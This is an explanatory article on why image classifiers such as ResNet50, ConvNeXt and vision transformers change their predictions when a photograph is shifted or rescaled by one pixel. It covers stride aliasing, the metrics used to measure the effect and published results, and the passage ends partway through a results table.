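# Why one-pixel shifts and rescalings change what image classifiers see

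## How image classifiers work and why they were expected to ignore small shifts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Researchers usually test them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "great white shark". People don't notice when one of these photographs is shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift can make a classifier change its answer or assign the same answer a much lower probability. Enlarging the picture by one pixel can have the same effect.

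*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) describes a test with a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white breed of dog. Azulay and Weiss placed the photograph inside a larger frame, filled in the surroundings with a simple algorithm so that no hard edge remained, and moved the dog vertically in tiny steps. They fed each version to InceptionResNet-V2, a 134-layer network that picks the right class for about 80% of ImageNet's test photographs. The probability it assigned to "kuvasz" dropped sharply between one position and the next, and even a one-pixel shift could cause this. They found similar drops when they slightly enlarged a picture of a lotion and when they used consecutive video frames in which an otter hardly moves.

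The people who build these networks had good reason to think small shifts would not change the output, because of how a network computes probabilities from pixels.

### From pixels to a prediction

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel consists of three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels on a side therefore contains 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its top-1 prediction.

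Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the dominant design of the 2010s, do this in layers. Their basic operation is convolution. The network lays a small grid of weights, called a filter, over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then slides the filter one pixel along and repeats this until it has covered the picture. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. Training sets the weights, so one filter may produce large values at vertical edges and another at a certain texture. Each layer has many filters and passes its feature maps to the next layer. Between convolutions, the network applies a simple function to each value, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

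*Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example. The image is a row of ten pixels, 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0, and the filter has the weights 1 0 1, so each output is the sum of one pixel and the pixel two places to its right. The resulting feature map is 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0. Shifting the image one pixel to the right also shifts the feature map one place to the right, giving 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0.

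An operation *f* is equivariant to a shift *g* if shifting a picture *I* and then applying *f* gives the same result as applying *f* and then shifting: *f(g(I)) = g(f(I))*. It is invariant if the shift leaves the output unchanged: *f(g(I)) = f(I)*. A program that outlines a dog should be equivariant, because the outline has to move with the dog, while a program that names the breed should be invariant. Convolution is equivariant but not invariant, and its equivariance holds only while the pattern stays away from the picture's edges.

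Global average pooling replaces each feature map with the average of all its values. In the example, the map's values add up to 6 both before and after the shift, so the average stays at 0.75. ResNet50, a widely used CNN, and InceptionResNet-V2 both end their convolutional part this way. The averages, one per feature map, form the feature vector. In the networks tested in *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024), this vector has between 512 and 2,048 entries. A last layer uses it to compute a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Azulay and Weiss prove in two lines that if every layer shifts its output along with its input, the sum over the final map cannot depend on where the pattern lies. Apart from edge effects, such a classifier would be exactly invariant to shifts for any picture.

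Real networks depart from this scheme by shrinking their feature maps, which they do by moving the filter two or more pixels at a time. The size of the step is called the stride. Larger steps subsample the map, so a stride of two keeps only every second value. Networks do this to save computing time, which grows with the area of the map a layer produces. Halving the map's sides cuts the work to a quarter. Mouton and colleagues repeat their example with a stride of two, and the averages (added here) show how subsampling affects the argument.

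| Position of the pattern | Map at stride 1 | Average | Map at stride 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0.75 | 0 1 1 0 | 0.5 |
| One pixel to the right | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0.75 | 0 0 2 2 | 1 |
| Two pixels to the right | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0.75 | 0 0 1 1 | 0.5 |

At stride two, a one-pixel move doubles the average, and a second move brings it back. The filter's output still contains ones and twos in alternation, but the stride picks out only the ones or only the twos, depending on where the pattern happens to lie. (Engineers know this kind of distortion as aliasing.)

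Many CNNs shrink their maps with max pooling instead, which slides a small window, typically two pixels by two, across the map in steps of two and keeps the largest value in each window. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, points out that this is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position, which preserves equivariance, and then discarding most of the results, which does not.

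### How a photograph reaches the network

A classifier normally takes images of one fixed size, so photographs of other sizes must be adjusted first. The documentation for PyTorch, a standard neural network library, prescribes resizing images for ResNet50 to 256 pixels, cropping them to the central 224 by 224 square, and bringing the pixel values to a common scale. Most research on ImageNet uses the same steps.

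The recipe's 224-pixel window fits into the 256-pixel square at 33 positions across and 33 down. That makes 1,089 possible crops, and the central one shows the dog no more accurately than its neighbours. In a one-pixel crop shift to the right, the window loses its leftmost column of pixels, gains a new column on the right, and every other column moves one place to the left. Shifman and Weiss regard crop shifts as the realistic kind of translation because they resemble the effect of turning a camera by a very small angle, which removes a sliver of the scene on one side and adds another on the other.

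Differences of this size also arise without camera movement. A photograph in the common 4:3 format, resized so that its shorter side measures 256 pixels, is 341 pixels long. That leaves 117 pixels to trim. Because this number is odd, the software has to take one more pixel from one end than from the other, and two programs may well round in opposite directions. Preparation also differs between models. InceptionResNet-V2 takes pictures of 299 pixels, and according to PyTorch's general guide, there is no standard way to prepare a picture. The right way depends on how the model was trained and can vary even between versions of its weights. Two systems are therefore likely to frame and scale the same photograph slightly differently.

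### Why designers expected stability

The hope that a network could ignore position predates the modern CNN. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) set out to fix a fault in an earlier network, the cognitron, which treated the same pattern at two positions as two different patterns. Many optical character readers of the time had a related weakness, because they could recognise a character only after its position had been normalised.

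The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. The S-cells lie in sheets, and all the cells in a sheet apply the same input connections at different places, which is effectively convolution. Each C-cell collects the outputs of a small neighbourhood of S-cells and responds strongly if at least one of them does. If the pattern moves a little, a different S-cell in the neighbourhood fires and the C-cell's response stays the same, much as in pooling. Each further pair of layers draws on a larger part of the input, until a single C-cell covers all of it. After simulating the network on a computer, Fukushima wrote that the response of the last layer was "not affected by the pattern's position at all", nor by a small change in the pattern's shape or size. The neocognitron also had fewer cells per sheet in deeper layers, so the thinning-out that upsets the averages in the table above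 was part of the design from the beginning.

Similar reasoning later reached students and the wider public. Kainz, in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Imperial College London, explains that if a picture moves slightly under a pooling window, the maximum in the window will usually stay the same, but adds that this is not the full story because of the stride. Others left out the caveat. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, collected statements of the belief that these networks ignore shifts, including one by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2018 that convolution makes networks "innately capture" the idea that an object keeps its identity as it slides around an image. Biscione and Bowers trace the belief partly to a confusion of equivariance with invariance. That seems right but incomplete, because the designers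 of ResNet50 added global average pooling, which would have made the argument for invariance sound if the feature maps had kept their full size.

Training gave another reason to expect classifiers to ignore small shifts. Developers usually take a new random crop of a photograph each time they show it to a network and keep the label the same, a form of data augmentation. Azulay and Weiss note that a network trained this way is as likely to receive a given picture as the same picture moved by one pixel. The network therefore had ample opportunity to learn that the difference is irrelevant, even if its architecture didn't guarantee it.

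Early evidence favoured this second ground. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Kauderer-Abrams's study of handwritten digits, found that augmentation did more for invariance than the architectural choices researchers usually discuss. Biscione and Bowers trained several CNNs to recognise small objects at one spot on a 224-pixel canvas, then tested them with the same objects elsewhere. Without earlier training, two older CNNs, AlexNet and VGG16, performed at chance away from the training spot. Prior training on ImageNet raised every network's accuracy. Biscione and Bowers suspected that the random crops were responsible, and they obtained a similar benefit in most cases by first training networks on simple objects scattered over the whole canvas.

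However, these experiments used large displacements and measured accuracy averaged over many positions, so a network could score well and still give a different answer at every tenth pixel.

The vision transformer, the design behind many of the large models of the 2020s, depends more heavily on training. It cuts the picture into a fixed grid of square patches instead of passing it through a stack of sliding filters. The patches are often 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-pixel picture gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. A learned formula turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and the network adds information about the patch's place in the grid. Cutting out the patches and applying the same formula to each is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. Later layers repeatedly combine information from all the tokens, and the classifier takes its feature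 vector from the result. Because the grid stays fixed when the picture moves, shifting the crop sideways by one pixel removes one column of pixels from every patch and adds another, so every token can change.

Its supporters expected training on enough varied pictures to make up for this and make a network robust without help from its design. Shifman and Weiss tested the idea on DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels on a huge collection of pictures. They moved the crop of a golf ball photograph sideways one pixel at a time, keeping the whole ball in view. The probability of "golf ball" still changed drastically within a few pixels.

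### One-pixel shifts and one-pixel attacks

The "one-pixel attack" described in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) differs from a one-pixel shift because the attacker recolours a single pixel without moving the picture. To find the right pixel and colour, Su and colleagues used an evolutionary search. It starts with 400 candidates, each consisting of two coordinates and three colour values. In each of up to 100 rounds, it produces 400 new candidates and keeps whichever candidates bring the network's probabilities closer to the wrong answer. For AlexNet, the search found a successful pixel in 16% of the ImageNet pictures they tried. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites versions of the attack aimed at pathology slides and facial-expression recognition, along with proposed defences.

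The better-known kind of adversarial example spreads its changes over all the pixels. The attacker computes a faint pattern of noise for one particular picture, often using the network's internal workings, and adds it to the picture, keeping the overall change small. Su and colleagues describe the one-pixel attack as the opposite method, since it alters only one pixel but can change that pixel by any amount.

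A one-pixel shift moves every pixel, and along a sharp edge it can turn a black value into a white one. A number-by-number comparison of the two pictures may therefore show a large difference where a viewer sees none. The shift also requires no search, because the same one is chosen before anyone has looked at the picture or the network and is applied to every photograph. The prediction still changes on some of them. Azulay and Weiss mention a common reply to work on adversarial examples, that the altered pictures are highly unnatural and nobody should expect a network to cope with them. That reply has little force here because the shifted photograph is as natural as the original.

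## How one-pixel changes are made and how their effect is measured

How often a one-pixel change alters a prediction depends on how the experimenter makes the change and what counts as a different answer. For ResNet50 alone, Azulay and Weiss report figures from 6% to 29%, using two tests and two publicly available trained copies of the network.

### Four ways to change a picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss randomly chose 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, made a pair of slightly different inputs from each, and compared a network's outputs for the two. They made the pairs in four ways.

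In one method, the crop shift, researchers choose a square of random size and position in the photograph and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels. Developers use the same procedure in training, so objects appear at sizes that are common there. Moving the square one pixel diagonally gives the second input. But the two inputs differ slightly at their borders, and the crop may already have cut off something that would help to identify the object. The size of the shift is also a little uncertain. If the square is 448 pixels wide in the original photograph, moving it one pixel there shifts the resized image by half a pixel. Shifman and Weiss avoid this by resizing the whole photograph before they move the crop window.

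The other three are embedded-image tests. In the simplest, Azulay and Weiss shrink the photograph until its shorter side measures 100 pixels, place it at random in a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and then move it by one pixel within the frame. A photograph in 4:3 format fills about 27% of the frame. No part of the photograph enters or leaves the frame, and every pixel keeps its exact value, so only the position changes. The drawback is that the input looks odd, with a hard edge around the photograph and objects much smaller than usual. Some ImageNet photographs have black borders, but Azulay and Weiss concede that they introduced this arrangement at the testing stage and that the networks had not trained on it. They reply that a fully invariant classifier would give the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, familiar or not.

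One variant softens the hard edge between the photograph and the black background. A simple inpainting algorithm replaces each black pixel with a weighted average of nearby non-black pixels. If predictions still change, the black edge can't be the whole explanation. But the background now depends on the photograph instead of being constant.

For the resizing test, Azulay and Weiss again use the black frame, keep the photograph's position fixed and enlarge it by one pixel, such as from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101. No part of the scene disappears, but the software recomputes every pixel of the photograph by interpolation. Different parts of the photograph also move by different amounts. If the top left corner stays fixed, the middle moves half a pixel to the right and the right edge moves a full pixel. The test combines a 1% enlargement with a range of small shifts, so a change in the classifier's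 answer could come from the enlargement, the shifts or the interpolation.

### Cyclic and fractional shifts

Crop shifts and embedded pictures both involve borders, which can themselves affect a network's output. A cyclic shift avoids this by bringing the pixels that leave on one side back in on the other, so the row 1 2 3 4 becomes 4 1 2 3. In a picture *W* pixels wide, column *w* of the shifted version is column *(w − Δ) mod W* of the original, where *Δ* is the size of the shift. Zhang used cyclic shifts on 32-by-32-pixel pictures and made the network's filters wrap around the edges too. No information is lost, and any change in the output must come from the network's own processing. For ImageNet, Zhang switched to crop shifts because they are closer to how people normally train and test these networks.

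The drawback of a cyclic shift is that it creates a seam. After a one-pixel shift to the right, the column from the far right of the scene stands next to the column from the far left, which no ordinary camera would produce. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, point to two exceptions. In retinal scans, the eye lies on a uniform background, so a cyclic shift looks just like a real one. In images from 360-degree cameras, the left and right edges show adjacent parts of the scene.

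They also object that whole-pixel shifts are a special case, because when a camera drifts past a scene, the image on its sensor rarely moves by an exact number of pixels. To define a fractional shift, they treat a row of pixels *x[n]* as samples from a continuous curve *z(t)*. Many curves pass through the same samples, so they use the only one with no detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent. With pixels one unit apart, shifting the row by *Δ* means reading the curve at *z(n + Δ)* instead of *z(n)*. In practice, to shift a picture by *m/n* of a pixel, they enlarge it *n* times, move it by *m* pixels and shrink it again.

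Bilinear interpolation, which needs less computation, takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. Shifting the row 0 0 4 0 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0 0 2 2 0. The peak is now half as high and twice as wide, so if a network's prediction changes, the blur may be the cause. Ideal interpolation preserves sharpness, but Michaeli and Soudry (2025) acknowledge in *Alias-Free ViT* that both it and cyclic shifting produce artefacts that natural pictures don't have. They therefore report results for cyclic shifts with ideal interpolation, for crop shifts, and for bilinear shifts in steps of a sixth of a pixel.

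### Counting changed answers

Azulay and Weiss use two measures. Let *c(I)* be the top-1 prediction for picture *I*, *I′* the altered picture and *pₖ(I)* the probability of class *k*. *E* stands for the average over all test pictures, and a statement in square brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

P(top-1 change) = *E [c(I′) ≠ c(I)]*

Mean absolute change = *E |pₖ(I′) − pₖ(I)|*, where *k = c(I)*

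P(top-1 change) is easy to interpret but ignores how much the network's output changes. Suppose a network gives "kuvasz" a probability of 0.41 and "Samoyed" 0.40, and the shift swaps the two values. The top-1 prediction changes, although the output has barely moved. If "kuvasz" instead falls from 0.95 to 0.55 and remains the top label, P(top-1 change) does not count this as a change. The second measure gives 0.01 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Azulay and Weiss added it partly to rule out the possibility that near ties explain their results.

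Mean absolute change has its own weaknesses, so it and P(top-1 change) are most useful together. An average of 0.04 could mean that every picture's probability changes by 0.04, or that one picture in twenty changes by 0.8 and the rest don't change. The average also depends on how a network scales its probabilities. Two networks that rank the classes identically have the same P(top-1 change), but their mean absolute change can differ if one is overconfident.

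### Consistency and the worst case

Later work mostly reports the share of answers that stay the same, which researchers call consistency. There are two versions. Shifman and Weiss compare each picture with a randomly shifted copy. If *T(I, Δ)* is the picture shifted by *Δ*, and the average runs over both pictures and permitted shifts, their formula is:

Consistency = *E [c(T(I, Δ)) = c(I)]*

Zhang compares two random shifts of the same picture:

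Consistency = *E [c(T(I, Δ₁)) = c(T(I, Δ₂))]*

Comparing the central crop with its neighbours can give a different consistency figure from comparing all pairs of crops, even for the same behaviour. Suppose a picture has nine possible crops, the central one and its eight neighbours, and one neighbour gets a different label from the rest. The centre agrees with seven of its eight neighbours, or 88%, while 28 of the 36 possible pairs agree, or 78%. If the centre is instead the only crop with a different label, the first figure drops to zero and the second stays at 78%. These differences partly cancel over many pictures, but consistency figures from different papers are directly comparable only if both the formula and the range of shifts match.

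Neither formula uses the correct label. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have perfect consistency, so researchers report accuracy alongside it.

Worst-case robustness is a stricter test. A picture counts only if its answer survives every shift in the permitted set:

Worst-case robustness = *E min [c(T(I, Δ)) = c(I)]*, with the minimum over all permitted *Δ*

Shifman and Weiss call this adversarial robustness because it gives the share of pictures that keep the same classification against an opponent who can only choose the shift. Michaeli and colleagues use a similar name, adversarial accuracy, for the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every shift. A picture that it gets wrong from the start therefore counts as a failure even if the wrong answer never changes. Their own network is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, so its adversarial accuracy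 equals its ordinary accuracy, 81.04%, while its adversarial robustness would be 100%.

Most kinds of adversarial example involve too many possible alterations to test them all, so researchers search for a harmful one by following the network's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect its error. With shifts, they can often test every one. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches on translations and rotations and found exhaustive search much stronger, because the error rises and falls so irregularly with position that a gradient search gets stuck. The paper also used a faster method, which tries *k* random transformations and keeps the worst. Its ImageNet grid has only five positions along each axis, from −24 to +24 pixels, so neighbouring positions are 12 pixels apart. The grid therefore tests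 how well a network tolerates displacement, but it can't show whether the network's answer changes from one pixel to the next.

A worst-case figure also depends heavily on how many changes are allowed. When Shifman and Weiss raised the largest shift from one pixel to nine, ResNet50's consistency fell from 94.50% to 91.60%, but its worst-case robustness fell from 86.45% to 69.78%. A limit of one pixel in each direction allows eight shifts and a limit of nine allows 360, and the classifier fails on a picture if it fails on any one of them.

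### What ResNet50's two scores reveal

ResNet50 keeps its label under 94.50% of random one-pixel crop shifts and changes it under the other 5.50%. Shifman and Weiss's mathematical bound for one-pixel shifts covers all crops displaced by up to one pixel along either axis or both. If the experiment used the same set, there are eight possible shifts for each picture: up, down, left, right and the four diagonals.

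If each shift failed independently, a picture would pass all eight with probability 0.945 to the eighth power, or about 0.64, so about 36% of pictures would fail at least once. The observed share is 13.55% (100% − 86.45%), so failures must cluster on certain pictures. The conclusion holds even without the diagonal shifts, because independence would still predict about 20% with only four shifts.

The same figures show roughly how fragile those pictures are. With eight shifts per picture and a 5.5% failure rate per shift, the average is 0.44 failures per picture. All of these failures fall on 13.55% of the pictures, so a picture that fails at all does so under about three of its eight shifts on average. The 5.5% rate therefore combines a rate of around 40% for these pictures with a rate of zero for the other six in seven or so, whose labels don't change under any one-pixel shift.

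Near ties between classes would produce this pattern. If two classes are almost equally probable for the central crop, several small shifts may each change the prediction, while none would if one class were far ahead. But clustering doesn't show that near ties are the cause, because a picture whose probabilities change greatly with each one-pixel shift would also fail repeatedly.

### Following a picture across many frames

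In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-P, a public test that uses sequences of pictures instead of a single pair. It turns each ImageNet validation picture into ten short sequences, one per perturbation, each with more than 30 frames. In the translation sequence, the picture slides from right to left one pixel per frame. Other sequences rotate, tilt or rescale it slightly, change its brightness, or add noise, blur or snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these perturbations and ask researchers to state whether they did. They allow ordinary random cropping, although it overlaps with the translation test.

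The basic measure is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the top-1 prediction differs from that of the frame before. With *xⱼ* for frame number *j*, and the average taken over all sequences and all frames after the first:

Flip probability = *E [c(xⱼ) ≠ c(xⱼ₋₁)]*

In the noise sequences, each frame adds new noise to the clean picture, so each prediction is compared with the one for the first frame. The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's on the same perturbation, which puts easy and hard perturbations on a common scale. The mean flip rate is the average over all ten perturbations. Papers quote both raw and normalised figures, which are easy to confuse. Zhang gives ResNet50's average as 7.9% before normalisation and 58.0% after it. The second figure means that ResNet50's predictions flip a little over half as often as AlexNet's. Both figures are averages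 over all ten perturbations, so neither is specific to shifts.

Because the measure compares neighbouring frames, it captures flicker but not drift. For example, if a classifier gives one label to the first 15 frames of a 31-frame sequence and another to the remaining 16, the measure counts only one flip in 30 steps, even though more than half of the frames have a different label from the first.

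Hendrycks and Dietterich did not use the probabilities themselves because networks differ in how well their probabilities match their actual accuracy. They did add the top-5 distance, which sums how many places each of the five most probable classes moves, without counting movement beyond the top five. An unchanged list scores 0, and a swap of the first two classes scores 2. This measure can detect changes among lower-ranked classes when the top prediction stays the same, but like the flip rate, it doesn't reflect how far apart the probabilities were.

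### Looking beneath the label

All these measures use the classifier's final output. Many systems discard that output and use the feature vector instead, for example to find similar pictures in a collection. A stable vector guarantees a stable label, but not the other way around, because the last layer divides the space of possible vectors into 1,000 regions, one for each class, and a vector can move a long way without leaving its region.

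Shifman and Weiss therefore needed a way to decide when a vector has changed by more than a negligible amount. Their solution is a retrieval test. For each test picture they search about 1,300 other pictures of the same class for the one with the most similar feature vector, then repeat the search with the shifted version. If *n(I)* is the picture retrieved for *I*, the measure is:

Nearest-neighbour agreement = *E [n(T(I, Δ)) = n(I)]*

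A worst-case version requires the same picture to be returned after every permitted shift. For ResNet50 and one-pixel crop shifts, agreement is 75.96% and the worst-case score is 46.33%, both far below the corresponding scores for labels.

The test may be too sensitive. Among 1,300 pictures of the same kind of object, two may be almost equally close to the test picture, and then a minute change in the vector can reverse their order. This is the near-tie problem again, and ties are likely to be common here. In one example, Shifman and Weiss cropped a photograph of a baby with a lens cap at 1,024 positions and used DINOv2 to retrieve a neighbour for each crop. The result alternated among only four pictures as the crop moved, and those pictures did resemble the original. That looks more like a near-tie among a few good matches than a large change in the representation. A changed neighbour still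 matters to somebody who runs an image search, but it doesn't show how far the vector moved. Reporting the distance between the two vectors as well would help show this.

### Can people see the difference?

Azulay and Weiss say that the difference between the two pictures is imperceptible in all four of their tests, and that people can recognise the objects equally well in both. They base this on looking at sample pairs themselves and report no experiment with other viewers. Shifman and Weiss likewise present example crops and leave readers to judge.

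Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested whether people notice small shifts. They cut a 256-pixel square from each of 50 photographs, then made other versions by moving the crop up to nine pixels. Participants saw an original and a second version side by side, in random order, and said whether the two were the same. Each participant judged 50 pairs, five for each size of shift from zero to nine pixels. They recruited 32 people and excluded two who failed a check on their answers, which left 150 responses for each size.

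| Shift in pixels | Responses of "same" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% |
| 9 | 10.0% |

People usually miss a one-pixel shift. In Ghildyal and Liu's study, viewers called 19.3% of the one-pixel pairs different, against 6.7% of the identical pairs, which suggests that they detected the shift in about one case in eight. "Imperceptible" is therefore somewhat too strong, at least for viewers who are looking for a shift, as these viewers were after being told that there might be one. In a pilot study without that hint, people tended to overlook the differences, and many were unsure whether the question was about the objects in the pictures.

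The experiment tested only crop shifts, not small photographs in black frames or one-pixel resizing. Viewers would probably notice the jump more easily if they flipped between the two versions on the same spot of a screen than if they compared them side by side. The experiment also measured whether people detect a shift, not whether they still recognize what is in the picture. Recognition matters more for judging a classifier, since a person who notices that the dog has moved still sees the same dog. An example from Ghildyal and Liu comes closer to testing recognition. Viewers chose which of two distorted pictures looked more like a reference, and nobody changed their choice after both distorted pictures had moved by one pixel.

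The measured size of a one-pixel shift depends on the picture, because a pixel-by-pixel comparison subtracts values at the same position, even if the shift has moved a different part of the scene there. In a flat grey sky, the difference is zero. In a pattern of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift can swap black and white at every pixel, which is the largest difference two pictures can have, yet the viewer sees the same stripes. Most photographs fall in between. Engstrom and colleagues make the same point when discussing definitions of adversarial examples. They note that a small pixel-by-pixel difference implies that two pictures look alike, but pictures that look alike can still have a large one.

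One-pixel shifts affect the standard measures of picture quality. Ghildyal and Liu used several of these measures to determine which of two distorted pictures was closer to a reference, then repeated the comparison after shifting the distorted pictures by one pixel. With plain pixel-by-pixel distance, the result reversed in 12% of cases for pictures about 64 pixels wide and in 4% for pictures about 256 pixels wide. Bhardwaj, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, ran a similar test on 64-pixel pictures. For two traditional measures that compare corresponding positions, a one-pixel shift lowered the score for agreement with human judgements by almost 12 points on one benchmark, while the score for their own learned measure fell by less than one point. They assumed that people's opinions would stay essentially the same after the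 shift and did not collect new judgements.

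## How often convolutional classifiers change their answer

When an ordinary crop of a photograph moves by one pixel, published convolutional networks change their top-1 prediction about 2% to 14% of the time. The rate depends on the network, and even on which trained copy of it the experimenter downloads. The 30% figure that accounts of this research often quote comes from tests on shrunken photographs placed inside a larger frame.

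### Six networks and four kinds of change

The 30% figure comes from Azulay and Weiss, who published their full measurements in 2019. To find out whether striking examples such as the kuvasz were typical, they tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, using the crop shift and the three embedded-image tests. VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNet-V2 came from Keras, a neural network library, and VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 came from PyTorch. VGG16 is the oldest of these designs and classifies 71.5% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, compared with 75.9% for ResNet50. Azulay and Weiss reported exact figures for the crop shift and the black frame.

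| Network | Crop shift: P(top-1 change) | Crop shift: mean absolute change | Black frame: P(top-1 change) | Black frame: mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 0.038 | 18% | 0.060 |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 0.027 | 11% | 0.030 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 0.040 | 20% | 0.086 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 0.058 | 29% | 0.093 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 0.045 | 19% | 0.079 |

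The other results, including all those for InceptionResNet-V2, appear only in a graph. Azulay and Weiss say its highest rates approach 30%.

In the table, only the Keras copy of ResNet50 changed its answer close to 30% of the time, and only in the black frame. The same copy changed its answer for 14% of the crop pairs, and the other four networks did so for 5% to 7%. The paper's introduction puts the chance that a one-pixel downward shift will change a network's output at up to 30% without mentioning the frame, which makes the number easy to quote out of context.

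With 1,000 photographs, a measured rate of 6.1% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the differences among the three PyTorch networks in the crop test could be due to chance. The two copies of ResNet50 differ by 8 points, far more than chance would explain. The Keras copy of ResNet50 is less stable than the PyTorch copy, but the reverse is true for VGG16 in the black frame, where the rate is 11% for Keras and 18% for PyTorch, so neither library's networks are more stable in general. Azulay and Weiss don't investigate the cause, which could be the training or how each library prepares its pictures. A failure rate reported for "ResNet50" therefore applies only to the set of weights tested.

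The mean absolute change also limits how common large changes can be. For the PyTorch ResNet50 under crop shifts, the mean is 0.04, so at most 8% of the photographs can have changed by 0.5 or more. A larger share would push the mean above 0.04 even if no other photograph changed. For the Keras ResNet50 in the black frame, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 19%. Falls from near certainty to below one half do happen, but they aren't the usual result of shifting an ordinary crop.

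### Ordinary crops with the whole object in view

In 2024, Shifman and Weiss tested classifiers by shifting the crop. They resized ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and randomly chose 1,000 whose main object lies inside every possible 224-pixel crop, which means it fits within the central 192 by 192 pixels that all the crops share. No shift could therefore push part of the object out of view. This selection also excludes close-ups that fill the frame, so the results may not hold exactly for ImageNet as a whole.

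The paper tests three ordinary convolutional networks: ResNet50, ConvNeXt-T (tiny) and ConvNeXt-L (large). ConvNeXt is a 2022 design that borrows several features from transformers. The table gives the share of changed labels, which is 100% minus the paper's figure for consistency or worst-case robustness.

| Network | Accuracy | Random shift, up to 1 pixel | Worst shift, up to 1 pixel | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
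|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 5.50% | 13.55% | 8.40% | 30.22% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% | 3.90% | 10.21% | 7.21% | 24.82% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 2.08% | 5.65% | 3.67% | 14.35% |

ResNet50's 5.50% is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured for the PyTorch copy, although they cut squares of random size and position and moved them diagonally. ConvNeXt-L changes its answer less than half as often as ResNet50, but it still gives about one photograph in 18 a different label in at least one neighbouring crop position.

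Much of the instability seems to come from moving the picture at all, rather than from how far it moves. Random shifts of up to nine pixels move the picture several times as far, on average, as one-pixel shifts, yet they change ResNet50's label only about one and a half times as often. If the label changed because the object had gradually drifted away from a familiar position, one-pixel shifts should change it much less often than they do.

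The feature vectors are less stable than the labels. In the retrieval test, which looks for the most similar picture of the same class, a random one-pixel shift changed the match 16.91% of the time for ConvNeXt-T and 13.67% for ConvNeXt-L. The worst one-pixel shift changed it 40.84% and 34.42% of the time.

The large version has nearly 50% fewer label changes than the small one, but only about 20% fewer retrieval changes. Part of its advantage may therefore come from clearer decisions between classes rather than steadier features. Shifman and Weiss likewise observe that a model's accuracy contributes to its robustness when robustness is measured by counting changed labels.

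*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) plots consistency figures that Zhang computed in 2019 against accuracy and finds that more accurate networks tend to be more consistent. But VGG networks are more consistent in this plot than standard ResNets of similar accuracy. In Azulay and Weiss's tests, too, VGG16 was about as stable as the more accurate ResNet50 in the PyTorch versions and much more stable in the Keras versions.

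### Searching for the worst position

Someone who wants a classifier to fail can try many framings of a photograph and keep the one it handles worst. Engstrom and colleagues did this with a ResNet50 that takes 299-pixel pictures. They combined 25 positions, shifted by up to 24 pixels, with 31 angles of up to 30 degrees, which made 775 versions of each photograph. The network classified 75.96% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

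| Change to the photograph | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, worst choice on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 73.24% | 60.42% |
| Rotation only | 67.90% | 44.98% |
| Shift and rotation | 63.39% | 31.42% |

A random shift lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points, but the worst shift for each photograph lowers it by more than fifteen. About a fifth of the photographs that the network had classified correctly are misclassified at one or more of the 25 positions. Random shifts can change many answers with only a small loss of accuracy, because some photographs go from wrong to right, which offsets losses, and others go from one wrong label to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

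Rotation lowers accuracy more than shifting does, so the drop to 31% does not show the effect of translation alone. When Engstrom and colleagues tried just ten random combinations of rotation and shift per photograph and kept the worst, accuracy fell to 47.83%. They needed only the network's answers and no knowledge of its internal workings. Most photographs failed under only a few of the combinations, but a significant minority failed under at least a fifth of them.

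Their grid is too coarse to show what a single pixel does. Michaeli and colleagues come much closer in their tests of an ordinary ConvNeXt-T, which they trained with filters that wrap around the picture's edges. It changed its label under 5.2% of random whole-pixel cyclic shifts and 8.0% of random half-pixel shifts. They then searched for the worst case in three sets of shifts, starting from an accuracy of 82.12%:

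| Permitted cyclic shifts | Accuracy under the worst shift |
|---|---|
| Whole pixels, up to 31 in each direction | 76.63% |
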